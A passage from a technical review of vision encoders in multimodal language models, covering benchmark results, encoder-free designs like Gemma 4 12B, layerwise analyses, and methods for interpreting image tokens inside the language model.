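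CLIP ViT-L/14 does badly on this test partly because the researchers chose pairs of pictures that it confuses. Nobody searched for pairs that SigLIP confuses. An encoder with just as many blind spots, but different ones, would score better.

Newer encoders score only slightly higher. Fang and colleagues attached several of them to the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model without training the encoders further.

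| Encoder | MMVP score | Pairs correct out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 31.3% | 47 |
| SigLIP, large | 33.3% | 50 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 37.3% | 56 |
| GenLIP, large | 38.0% | 57 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 36.7% | 55 |
| GenLIP, giant | 40.0% | 60 |

The large versions of GenLIP and SigLIP 2 differ by one pair. With 150 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the order of the newer encoders is uncertain. All of them score far below people, but part of the gap may arise because a language model this small fails to use good encoder features. The scores are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

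A companion test, MMVP-VLM, leaves out the language model and checks whether an encoder matches two pictures to two short descriptions. In 2024 CLIP ViT-L/14 got 19.3% of the pairs right, and a SigLIP encoder with about twice as many parameters got 37.8%. SigLIP scored 66.7% on colour but only 20% each on text and relative position. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that these category scores are rough, because each category has 15 pairs and one pair moves the score by 6.67 points.

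Matching pictures to text can also miss information that an encoder does record. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) compared two ways of retrieving pictures by their pattern from the same small CLIP model. The model's native method had a mean average precision of 0.36, where 1 means that all the right pictures come first. A method matched to pattern reached 0.83. The encoder was unchanged, so much of the pattern information was already there.

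Combining two encoders can improve a model at some tasks but make it worse at others. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 vectors into CLIP's, MMVP scores rose until DINOv2 made up three quarters of the mixture, but the model got worse at following instructions. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) reports that one combination of the two raised the score for locating a described object from 72.3 with CLIP alone to 75.9, but lowered the score for questions about text in pictures from 45.8 to 15.2. Another version of the same combination scored only 28.0 on locating objects, so the result also depends heavily on the setup.

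### Rebuilding the picture from the vectors

A small CLIP encoder turns the 150,528 colour values of an image (224 × 224 × 3) into the same number of output values (14 × 14 × 768). *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much detail survives by leaving the encoder unchanged and training a decoder to rebuild the picture from the encoder's vectors.

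SigLIP 2 allowed better image reconstructions than SigLIP at all four resolutions tested. The two have the same architecture, so SigLIP 2's added training tasks probably explain most of the difference, although it also learned from captions in more languages. The researchers judged each reconstruction by how similar its CLIP or SigLIP 2 vector was to the original image's. That measure could miss details that these encoders confuse.

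Their colour experiment gives stronger evidence about what the patch vectors contain. They found one matrix Q that turns the patch vectors of a photo into those of the same photo with red and blue swapped. When they applied Q to the vectors of new photos, the decoder produced pictures with red and blue swapped. So the patch vectors contain colour information in a form that a single linear operation can change.

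Good-looking reconstructions can still be wrong in detail. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt pictures from DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 vectors and got better scores than with SD-VAE, a widely used network for compressing and restoring images. But their score, rFID, compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, not each picture with its original. They also trained the decoder to make realistic images, so it can fill in missing detail with plausible texture.

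A pixel-by-pixel measure is harder to satisfy in this way. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/e)

where e is the typical error of a colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, report a PSNR of 18.93 for the standard method, which uses only the encoder's last layer. That corresponds to an error of about 29 levels. When they summed the outputs of 23 of the 24 layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the PSNR rose to 27.03 and the error fell to about 11 levels. According to *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026), layer 11 alone gives 25.13 with a different decoder, or about 14 levels.

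Much of the fine detail is therefore still present halfway through the encoder but harder to recover at the end, so a multimodal model that takes only the last layer's output has less usable detail. Even an average error of 11 levels doesn't guarantee that a line of small print survives, because the average covers whole photographs, which consist mostly of smooth areas.

CLIP's summary vector specifies far less. A generator called unCLIP makes pictures from that vector alone, and repeated runs produce different pictures. Whatever varies between them is something the vector leaves open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, used such a generator to improve the encoder. They kept the generator G fixed and adjusted the encoder E to maximise

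log p_G(x | E(x))

averaged over many pictures x. This makes the original picture more probable given its vector, so the vector has to specify more of it.

Related methods are still making modest progress on MMVP-VLM. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports 26.7% for an improved CLIP ViT-L and 31.8% for an improved MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on different data. Both scores are below the 37.8% that the larger SigLIP encoder reached in 2024 without such improvements.

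Encoders that allow better image reconstruction aren't reliably more useful to a language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models and measured each combination on 11 benchmarks. For encoders that output discrete codes, they compared the benchmark results with a test of how well text and faces survive reconstruction. For text, the rank correlation between the two was 0.36 with one language model, −0.31 with another and −0.98 with the third.

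Yang and colleagues predicted the results much better by measuring whether pictures with similar patch vectors also had captions that were similar inside the language model. Across all 70 encoders, this measure's rank correlation with benchmark results was between 0.82 and 0.90. For average performance on such benchmarks, grouping pictures as the language model groups their descriptions seems to matter more than preserving every pixel. An average over 11 benchmarks can still hide a weakness in tasks that depend on one small detail, such as the number of legs on an ostrich.

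## Do models without a vision encoder see raw pixels?

An encoder-free model has no separate network to process the picture before the language model does. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* announced an open-weight model of this kind in June 2026 and states that image and sound inputs "flow directly into the LLM backbone". This is a fair description of the model's input, but experiments on its internal vectors suggest that the first quarter of its layers do much the same work as an encoder.

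### How pixels and sound become tokens

Gemma 4 12B works with patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each of which has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 colour values. The model multiplies these values, x, by one learned matrix W to get a vector of 3,840 numbers, the size of all its token vectors. It then adds one learned vector for the patch's column and another for its row, and rescales the result:

z = LayerNorm(Wx + p_column + p_row)

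According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), this step has 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder. The encoder, which the larger Gemma 4 models still use, is a 27-layer vision transformer (InfoQ, 2026). Google removed it because separate encoders add delay and take up memory.

Even this single multiplication can lose information, because its output has fewer numbers than its input. W turns at least 6,912 − 3,840 = 3,072 independent patterns of colour values into zeros, so adding one of them to a patch changes the pixels but not the token. The loss may be slight for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and training can adjust W to keep the patterns that matter most.

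The step for sound is even simpler. The model receives 16,000 samples of the sound wave per second and cuts them into 40-millisecond slices of 640 samples each, which gives 25 tokens per second. One linear projection turns each slice's 640 numbers into 3,840. This projection can keep all the information in the slice, since its output is larger than its input. The model adds no position vector, because the order of the tokens already gives the order in time.

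Thinking Machines' open-weight model Inkling-Small does a little more processing at this stage. Each patch passes through a four-layer network that merges neighbouring pixels step by step into one vector, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains. For sound, the software first computes a spectrogram, which records the strength of the sound in each frequency band. It then sorts each strength into one of a fixed number of levels, which discards small differences in loudness within a level. The model looks up a learned vector for each level and adds these vectors together.

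| | Gemma 4 12B | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Image patch | 48 × 48 pixels | 40 × 40 pixels |
| Colour values per patch | 6,912 | 4,800 |
| Conversion of a patch | one matrix | four-layer network |
| Numbers per token | 3,840 | 4,096 |
| Sound input | samples of the sound wave | spectrogram values sorted into levels |
| Transformer layers | 48 | 42 |

The term "encoder-free" is therefore a matter of degree. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* uses it for this design, while the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* mentions a "hierarchical patch encoder". In both Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, an image token contains information from only its own patch when it enters the first transformer layer, whereas a vision transformer's output already combines information from the whole picture.

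Adept's Fuyu-8B, released in 2023, had already fed linearly projected patches to a language model. EVE, which followed in 2024, also ran without a vision encoder, but its training pulled its image vectors toward those of a pretrained one.

### The early layers take over the encoder's work

A separate vision encoder produces the same vectors for a picture whatever text or sound comes with it. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small do the same. They kept one input fixed, changed the others and compared the vectors of the fixed input's tokens at every layer.

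Their measure, CKA, compares two sets of vectors for the same tokens:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the linear form of CKA. X and Y have one row per token and a mean of zero in every column, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same arrangement in both sets, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

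For sound, the researchers paired each of 1,000 speech recordings with a neutral sentence and a picture of a plain gradient. They then replaced the sentence with a request to transcribe the speech or name the emotion, replaced the gradient with a real photograph, or changed both. In Gemma, the CKA of the audio tokens stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48, then gradually fell. When they added a matching or a wrong caption to 797 photographs, the CKA of the image tokens stayed close to 1 up to layer 12, then dropped quickly.

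Gemma's design would have allowed it to mix text, pictures and sound earlier, in the sixth layer. In five of every six layers, a token can draw only on tokens within a limited distance, but in the sixth it can draw on the whole sequence.

In Inkling-Small, by contrast, the CKA of the audio tokens stayed very high until the last layer, and the image tokens became only slightly sensitive to the other inputs after layer 10. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the model barely combines images and sound.

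A patching experiment showed that the model does combine its inputs. Harwath and colleagues used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions designed to require both a picture and a recording to answer. They ran the question, picture and recording through the model separately up to layer L, with padding in place of the missing inputs. Then they joined the resulting vectors and let the remaining layers process them together. If the model relies on the layers up to L to combine the inputs, accuracy should fall.

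With normal processing, Gemma answered 40.4% correctly and Inkling-Small 43.8%. Keeping the inputs apart until about layer 12 made little difference. Keeping them apart for longer reduced Gemma's accuracy to the chance level of 25% and Inkling-Small's to about 37%. Since both models started less than 20 points above chance, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the test could miss a small benefit from earlier mixing. But it does show that the models can reach about the same accuracy on this task without early mixing.

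The boundary tokens, which mark where one type of input ends and the next begins, probably explain why Inkling-Small got worse even though its image and audio vectors hardly changed. After layer 12, the boundary tokens' vectors differed sharply between joint and separate processing, while those of the picture, sound and question tokens remained similar. Harwath and colleagues conclude that Inkling-Small stores combined information mainly in the boundary tokens. This is reasonable, but a similarity measure can't show that the answers depend on those tokens.

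The early layers also process speech in the same order as a dedicated speech encoder. In Gemma, the vectors' similarity to an ordinary spectrogram rose to 0.95 by layer 3, although the model receives only the sound wave. Information about speech sounds peaked at layer 8, and information about which word was spoken peaked at layer 9. From layer 10 on, the vectors increasingly matched the meaning of the whole sentence.

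These layers do about as well as dedicated encoders on some tasks and worse on others. Harwath and colleagues used the vectors from Gemma's first 12 layers for standard speech tasks. These vectors were about as good as those of established speech encoders for recognising commands and emotions. But for transcription, the word error rate was 9.6%, compared with 3.6% for the speech encoder HuBERT Large. On ten image classification and grouping tasks, vectors from layer 10 scored 58.4 on average, compared with 73.6 for a small SigLIP 2 encoder. The gap was widest for fine distinctions such as pet breeds, where the layer 10 vectors scored 53.7 and SigLIP 2 scored 92.9.

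Without a separate encoder, the language model has to use some of its own capacity to do the encoder's work. Gemma's first 12 layers have 2.73 billion parameters, though they also process text. The researchers trained smaller networks to imitate how these layers process sound, and one about 7% of their size kept most of the performance on speech tasks.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found a similar shift in models they trained. Image tokens moved away from their starting vectors at much earlier layers in models without an encoder than in models with one, while text tokens changed in almost the same way in both. This comparison is stronger evidence that the early layers make up for the missing encoder, because the two designs used the same training data and language model sizes.

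### How much does the picture help?

Vectors that resemble an encoder's may still carry too little detail. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much a picture helps a model predict the text that goes with it. They compared the model's loss on the same text when it was given the real picture, a shuffled version, and a uniform grey picture of the same size. They made the shuffled version by cutting the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and rearranging them at random.

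The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 1/e, or about 37%. If a picture lowers the loss by d nats, the correct tokens become e^d times as probable on average (geometric mean), so a reduction of 0.7 nats roughly doubles their probability.

Ge and colleagues call the total reduction visual information gain and split it in two:

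total gain = L_uniform − L_real

global information = L_uniform − L_shuffled

layout information = L_shuffled − L_real

Global information, such as colours and textures, is what the model can get from the squares in any order. Layout information depends on how the squares are arranged. The model needs layout information to read a line of text, because the letters have to be in the right order.

The researchers trained small encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, as well as versions with a SigLIP 2 encoder that they left unchanged. These are the losses, in nats, for a 323-million-parameter model after training on 40 billion tokens:

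| | Documents, no encoder | Documents, SigLIP 2 | Captions, no encoder | Captions, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform picture | 1.62 | 1.75 | 3.29 | 3.61 |
| Shuffled picture | 1.58 | 1.62 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Real picture | 1.52 | 0.92 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Global information | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Layout information | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

With shuffled pictures, the losses with and without the encoder differed by at most 0.04 nats on five of the six picture types. The encoder's advantage appeared only when the picture was intact. Ge and colleagues conclude that a pretrained encoder mostly supplies layout information, above all the ability to read. But SigLIP 2 was trained on intact pictures, so it may handle shuffled ones badly. The test could then understate how much the encoder helps with the content of individual squares.

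When the picture was grey, the model with an encoder did worse than the one without, because it had come to rely on pictures. A large total gain can therefore reflect dependence on the picture as well as skill at using it, so the researchers warn against comparing total gains between models.

The difference in layout information also appears in the models' answers. On digits in answers about documents, the real picture raised the accuracy of the model with an encoder from 62.4% to 89.9%, but raised that of the encoder-free models by only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The encoder-free models' loss on document text still fell during training, from 2.35 to 1.52 nats for the 323-million-parameter model. Replacing the picture with grey never raised that model's loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting the text better without the picture.

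Substitutes for the encoder that needed less compute didn't close the gap. Layout information on documents stayed at about 0.04 nats with nearly twice as much document text in the training data. It was only 0.01 nats with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which used up the training budget after fewer pictures. In a short run of 8 billion tokens, an untrained copy of SigLIP 2's architecture did no better than a single matrix, so the encoder's benefit at this stage came from what it had already learned rather than its architecture.

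Released encoder-free models, which have had much more training, do far better. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, depending on the version and settings. Two other encoder-free families, NEO and Mono-InternVL, had 0.60 to 0.72. Recent models with encoders, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, had 0.65 to 0.82. The correct arrangement therefore made the right tokens 1.7 to 2.1 times as likely for the encoder-free models and 1.9 to 2.3 times as likely for those with encoders.

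A model with an encoder can still have a low value. The older LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder receives pictures at only 336 by 336 pixels, had 0.19 nats. Mono-InternVL-2B's value rose from 0.27 nats after its first training stage to 0.72 at the end of training. The stages differed in data and method as well as length, so it isn't clear what caused the rise.

### Are encoders still needed?

Studies seem to disagree about whether a separate vision encoder helps, partly because the models they compare start with different amounts of training. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, 2025) compared designs with and without an encoder, with every part trained from scratch. The encoder had no inherent advantage, and the models without one performed better at small sizes and took fewer resources to train. These results don't settle whether to use an already trained encoder.

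Chen and colleagues tested that case with 11 pairs of models of 1.1 to 44 billion parameters. One model in each pair had a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, which continued training along with the language model. On ordinary text, the two designs did equally well for the same amount of computation. On text that accompanied pictures, the encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same loss. This gap narrowed as the budget grew, and at the largest budget used for the estimates they needed about 1.6 times as much.

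To estimate where the gap would close, they fitted a curve to each design:

L(C) = E + K C^(−γ)

C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and K and γ are fitted numbers. The curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, with an 80% interval from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². Chen and colleagues estimate that the main training of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, took about 10²⁵ operations.

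This estimate extrapolates beyond the tested budgets and assumes that E is the same for both designs. Under that assumption, the curves must cross because the encoder-free loss falls faster, and the data determine only where. The estimate also keeps the encoder at a fixed size, though a developer with a larger budget could use a bigger one.

Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up with models that have an encoder first on science and mathematics figures, then on charts, and much later on screenshots, documents and photo captions. Ge and colleagues found the smallest gaps in layout information for figures and charts, and the largest for the other three types. If layout information in their small models kept growing at the same rate, matching the encoder would take about 130 billion training tokens for charts and more than 900 billion for documents. Progress may be less steady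 than that, because Chen and colleagues saw the loss of encoder-free models fall slowly at first and then sharply. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645 across the sharp drop.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tuna-2*, compared two models built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Tuna-R with a SigLIP 2 vision encoder and Tuna-2 without one. They trained both to answer questions about pictures and to produce pictures, using 550 million pairs of images and text. They report that Tuna-R was ahead early in training on three tests of picture understanding, but that Tuna-2 later passed it on all three.

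| Test | Tuna-R (encoder) | Tuna-2 (no encoder) |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| MMVP (pictures that CLIP confuses) | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| V* (small details) | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| CountBench (counting) | 77.8 | 81.7 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 67.9 | 67.7 |

Most of the differences are small. On MMVP, the lead is 8 of the 300 questions. These scores appear to count single questions, so they aren't comparable with scores for pairs. Tuna-R remained slightly better at generating images. The comparison supports the claim that an encoder is unnecessary after enough training, but it is weak evidence that removing one improves a model.

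The released Gemma 4 models allow a comparison, although they also differ in size. With up to 1,120 image tokens, the 12B model, which has no vision encoder, had an error score of 0.164 on a document-parsing test. Two models with encoders, the 26B and the much smaller E4B, scored 0.149 and 0.181. With only 280 image tokens, the 12B model did worse than E4B, as Ge and colleagues point out. Its disadvantage in reading therefore seems larger when each picture gets few tokens.

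Results for speech are also mixed. In Google DeepMind's speech translation tests, the 12B model performed about as well as E4B, scoring 50.5 against 49.4 from Russian to English. But Harwath and colleagues cite Ding's measurements on another set of recordings, in which the 12B model got 23.9% of words wrong and E4B got 11.1% wrong.

Taken together, the studies suggest that a pretrained encoder helps most when the model gets little training or the task is reading text, and that its advantage shrinks with more training. They don't establish how much training an encoder-free model needs for documents, or whether a large encoder-free model would beat a model with an encoder given the same compute.

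### What "sees pixels" can mean here

Gemma 4 12B receives resized pixels that one matrix has mixed together. By layer 12, each image token has passed through a dozen rounds of attention and feed-forward updates, and its vector serves much the same purpose as an encoder's output. The layers that produce the answer therefore don't work on anything like a copy of the picture.

During training, errors in the 12B model's text output can change W and every layer after it. The other Gemma 4 models used encoders that stayed fixed during the main training phase, so such errors could not change which details the encoders kept. An encoder-free model could therefore learn to keep a detail that a caption-trained encoder tends to drop, such as which way a dog faces.

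Which visual details a model learns to represent depends on its training text. In the models that Chen and colleagues trained, the loss covered only text tokens, so training improved image processing only where that helped predict text. If the text rarely depends on the exact number of an animal's legs, training does little to make the model represent that number, with or without an encoder. The edited photograph of a three-legged ostrich is therefore as useful a test for an encoder-free model as for any other.

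## What do image tokens represent inside the language model?

With or without a separate encoder, the later layers of the language model receive a picture as one vector per image token. Researchers try to interpret these vectors by comparing them with vectors that the same model uses for text. The number of image tokens they can interpret depends heavily on which text vectors they choose.

### Three ways to put an image token into words

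The three main methods all score the image token's vector h against labelled reference vectors and return the labels with the highest scores.

EmbeddingLens uses the model's input vocabulary, the table that supplies each text token's starting vector. For a reference vector r, the score is the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction and ignores length:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

The logit lens takes an image token's vector at an earlier layer and multiplies it by the output matrix, which normally turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Each vocabulary token's score is the dot product h · r, where h is the image token's vector and r is the matrix's vector for that vocabulary token. A long r can therefore score higher than one that is better aligned with h. If h is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 0) scores 1.8, while a vector identical to h scores 1.

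LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, compares image tokens with words in the context of captions from the Visual Genome dataset. It stores the words' vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. It again scores matches by cosine similarity, and an image token from one layer can match a word vector from another.

Here are the results for one randomly chosen patch, at layer 16 of a model that combines the OLMo language model with a CLIP encoder:

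| Method | Reference vectors | Three closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | input vocabulary | "him", "men", "Boys" |
| Logit lens | output vocabulary | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
| LatentLens | words in captions | "man with balding head standing near cart"; "diners, four of whom are toasting"; "older man sitting on wooden bench" |

EmbeddingLens and LatentLens both point to men, while the logit lens gives nothing useful. LatentLens matches a single word in each caption, which in the second caption is "whom". The vector for "whom" contains information from "diners, four of" because a position in the language model can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The words "are toasting" come after "whom", so they did not affect the match and may be unrelated to the picture.

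The logit lens uses the output vocabulary, which serves to predict the next token, so its results can reflect what might follow a word instead of the word itself. For example, on a picture of printed text, LatentLens matched one image token to "couch". For the same token, the logit lens gave "es" and "potato", which would continue the word as "couches" or "couch potato".

### How many image tokens have a readable match?

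Krojer and colleagues applied all three methods to 15 models. Nine were the pairings in which they had trained only the connector, and six were finished models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they examined the tokens from 100 random patches at several layers.

GPT-5 judged each token using the picture, with a box around the patch and its immediate neighbours, and the five closest words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related concept, or something elsewhere in the picture. On average, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

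To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4%. Since chance alone would give about 51% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

κ = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

The agreement is substantial, but the criterion is lenient. Only 65 to 75% of the related words named something visible in the boxed region, so 68% isn't the share of tokens that LatentLens describes accurately. But chance matches explain only a small part of the result. The judge accepted about 12% of one connector's tokens after 100 of the 12,000 training steps, when that connector had learned very little.

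The older methods can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the model and layer. The logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens readable in the early layers of the nine pairings, but 60 to 80% in the late layers of those with OLMo. EmbeddingLens made 34 to 62% readable in the OLMo pairings and less than 20% in those with Qwen2. With LatentLens, 60 to 85% of tokens were readable at every layer in almost all nine pairings.

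Two of the larger finished models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached only 33 to 35% with LatentLens. In November 2026 the researchers traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few caption vectors that were closest to most image tokens whatever the picture showed. Hubs can arise when many vectors point in similar directions, as Jeong and Song, in *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs*, found for image vectors in several older models. The correction standardises each number in a vector:

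z_d = (h_d − μ_d) / σ_d

Here μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of the vectors' d-th number, computed separately for image tokens and caption words. With this correction, roughly 50 to 80% of the two models' tokens were interpretable across all layers. The 68% average doesn't include the correction, so it probably understates how many tokens have a readable match.

### Why early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

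Krojer and colleagues found that when image tokens enter the language model, the text vectors they most resemble usually come from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, rather than from words that are also just entering the model. When Qwen2 was paired with SigLIP, the closest text vectors came from layer 16 whichever layer the image token was in.

The likely reason is that image tokens arrive with context that text tokens gain only over the language model's first several layers. A text token starts with the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has the same starting vector whether the text is about rivers or money. The first few layers add information from the surrounding words, and by layer 4 the vector's cosine similarity to its starting point is often below 0.4. An image token has already gone through a similar process in the vision encoder, which adds information from all the other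 patches. In encoder-free models, the language model's early layers have to add this context to image tokens.

In the nine pairings, image tokens then changed little. Their similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. This may be partly because image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, if an update of length 5 is added at right angles to a vector of length 5, the result has a similarity of 0.71 to the original. If the vector has length 100, the similarity is 0.999.

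Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, tested the role of vector length in LLaVA-1.5-7B by shrinking its image vectors to a hundredth of their original length. The early layers then transformed the image vectors much as they transform text, but the model understood pictures less well. The researchers also trained versions in which image tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the normal model. So LLaVA-1.5 does not need its first few layers to process images.

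This may not hold for models whose developers also trained the language model on images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, image tokens at the input were most similar to the vectors of text tokens at layer 4, and their similarity to their own starting vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers.

### What the nearest phrase leaves out

The closest phrase in a store can still be a poor match. For one image token in the OLMo and CLIP pairing, it was "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", where the matched word was "building" and the similarity was 0.415. The share of the vector's squared length that lies along the matched direction is the square of this number:

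cos²(h, r) = 0.415² ≈ 0.17

The other 83% lies in other directions. Some of it may be the same for every picture and therefore uninformative, but it could include details the phrase doesn't mention.

Individual details in the phrase may also be wrong. Krojer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new phrases and kept those that matched better. For this token, "grand arched beige building" raised the similarity to 0.463, or about 21% of the squared length. The color in the description changed from white and black to beige because the store of phrases had changed. The search found a better phrase for 17 of the 20 tokens they tried.

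The Visual Genome captions are also mostly about objects, and nouns made up 45 to 50% of the matches. If a photograph of an ostrich were edited to give the bird a third leg, a token's nearest phrase could still be "large bird", even if its vector had changed.

The connector's training also affects what image tokens represent. When the researchers retrained the same design with a different random seed, on average only half of each token's five closest words stayed the same, although the new ones had similar meanings. They also trained a connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". Image tokens may therefore resemble words largely because training on captions rewards that resemblance. A connector trained for another purpose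 could store information in a form that matches no caption.

Interpretable tokens don't guarantee good captions. Models with a DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable tokens as those with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the others. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they matched to the tokens affects what a model writes.

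### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Fan and colleagues' method, EmbedLens, uses the same formula as EmbeddingLens, the comparison with the input vocabulary, but adds a way of sorting image tokens by their similarity within and across pictures. They grouped the 576 tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B receives for a picture, using a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and looked for groups that recurred in other pictures.

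About 60% of the tokens were "alive", meaning they varied with the picture and lay closer to text vectors. About 30% were "dead" tokens, which had nearly the same vectors in every picture and received little attention from the text. The rest were "sink" tokens, whose vectors were also nearly constant. Some sinks had unusually large values in the encoder's last layer, and their closest match in the input vocabulary was the word fragment "igh". Others received a lot of attention inside the language model, and their closest match was "jav".

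Fan and colleagues tested which tokens mattered by removing the dead ones before the language model's first layer. As a control, they removed an equal number of other tokens, chosen at random.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Sink | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| Dead | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
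| Random others | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 |

Removing the sink tokens did not make the model worse, and removing the dead tokens made it better at locating objects. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered every score, so the dead tokens were less useful than the rest.

These proportions don't apply to all multimodal models. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL did not have the repetitive groups. The waste in LLaVA-1.5 probably comes mainly from its CLIP encoder.

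The words closest to an alive token do not necessarily name an object. Among tokens inside the box around a labelled object, only about 2% had the object's label among their closest words at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. This test is strict, because "wheel" would not count for a patch of a bicycle. The judge in the LatentLens study would have accepted "wheel", which is one reason the two studies report such different numbers.

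A single token can also hold several properties. Fan and colleagues made pictures in which one small object or a few characters fitted inside a single patch. The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of these it also gave the right colour and number. Its answers about colour were less reliable when the surroundings had a different colour. In one case it called a digit 9 green, and still did after the researchers recoloured it blue. When they changed the colour of the surroundings instead, the answer changed with it.

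Fan and colleagues then tested how much processing image tokens need inside the language model. They trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 without attention between image tokens and another without feed-forward updates to them. Scores on general questions fell by at most 0.9 points, and scores for resisting hallucination rose slightly. The score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 in one version and to 50.6 in the other. They attribute the larger drop to the missing attention, which is plausible because finding an object requires comparing patches, but their appendix lists the larger drop for the version without feed-forward updates.

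The encoder and connector in LLaVA-1.5 therefore seem to do most of the visual processing needed for general questions, and the text tokens can use the result directly. The original model may still use its later image processing, because the new versions could learn during training to work without it.

### Object, position and colour axes

A method that describes image tokens with words tends to miss properties that have no obvious word, such as a patch's exact position in the picture. Colour words made up only 3 to 6% of the LatentLens matches, and shape words and texture words each made up less than 1%.

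Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, used independent component analysis, which needs no vocabulary. It treats each vector, after subtracting the average, as a mixture of k fixed directions, or axes:

h ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_k a_k

The method chooses the axes a₁ to a_k so that the scores s₁ to s_k are as independent of one another as possible across all image tokens. The researchers then look at the patches that score highest on each axis to find out what it stands for.

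Researchers ran 740 photographs through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with no accompanying question, and computed 740 axes for each layer. In Qwen3-VL, they found axes for broccoli, zebras, the upper left and lower right of the picture, and black regions. The image-token vectors therefore record a patch's position and appearance as well as the kind of object it shows.

They also counted the object and position axes. They classed an axis as an object axis if most of its 100 highest-scoring tokens lay on the same kind of object, and as a position axis if most of those tokens came from nearly the same place in the picture. Object axes were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle ones. In LLaVA and Gemma, they became more common again in the later layers. In Qwen, they stayed rare, while position axes became much more common. The evidence on colour consists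 only of examples.

If the number of object axes drops, the model may still have the same information about objects, spread over several axes. The counts could also be too high. The 100 tokens can come from the same photograph, so an axis that responds to a single picture of a zebra could count as an object axis. The trends in Qwen remained with 74 or 265 axes instead of 740, although the percentages changed. As with probes, finding an axis for a property doesn't show that the model uses it.

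### Features that text and images share

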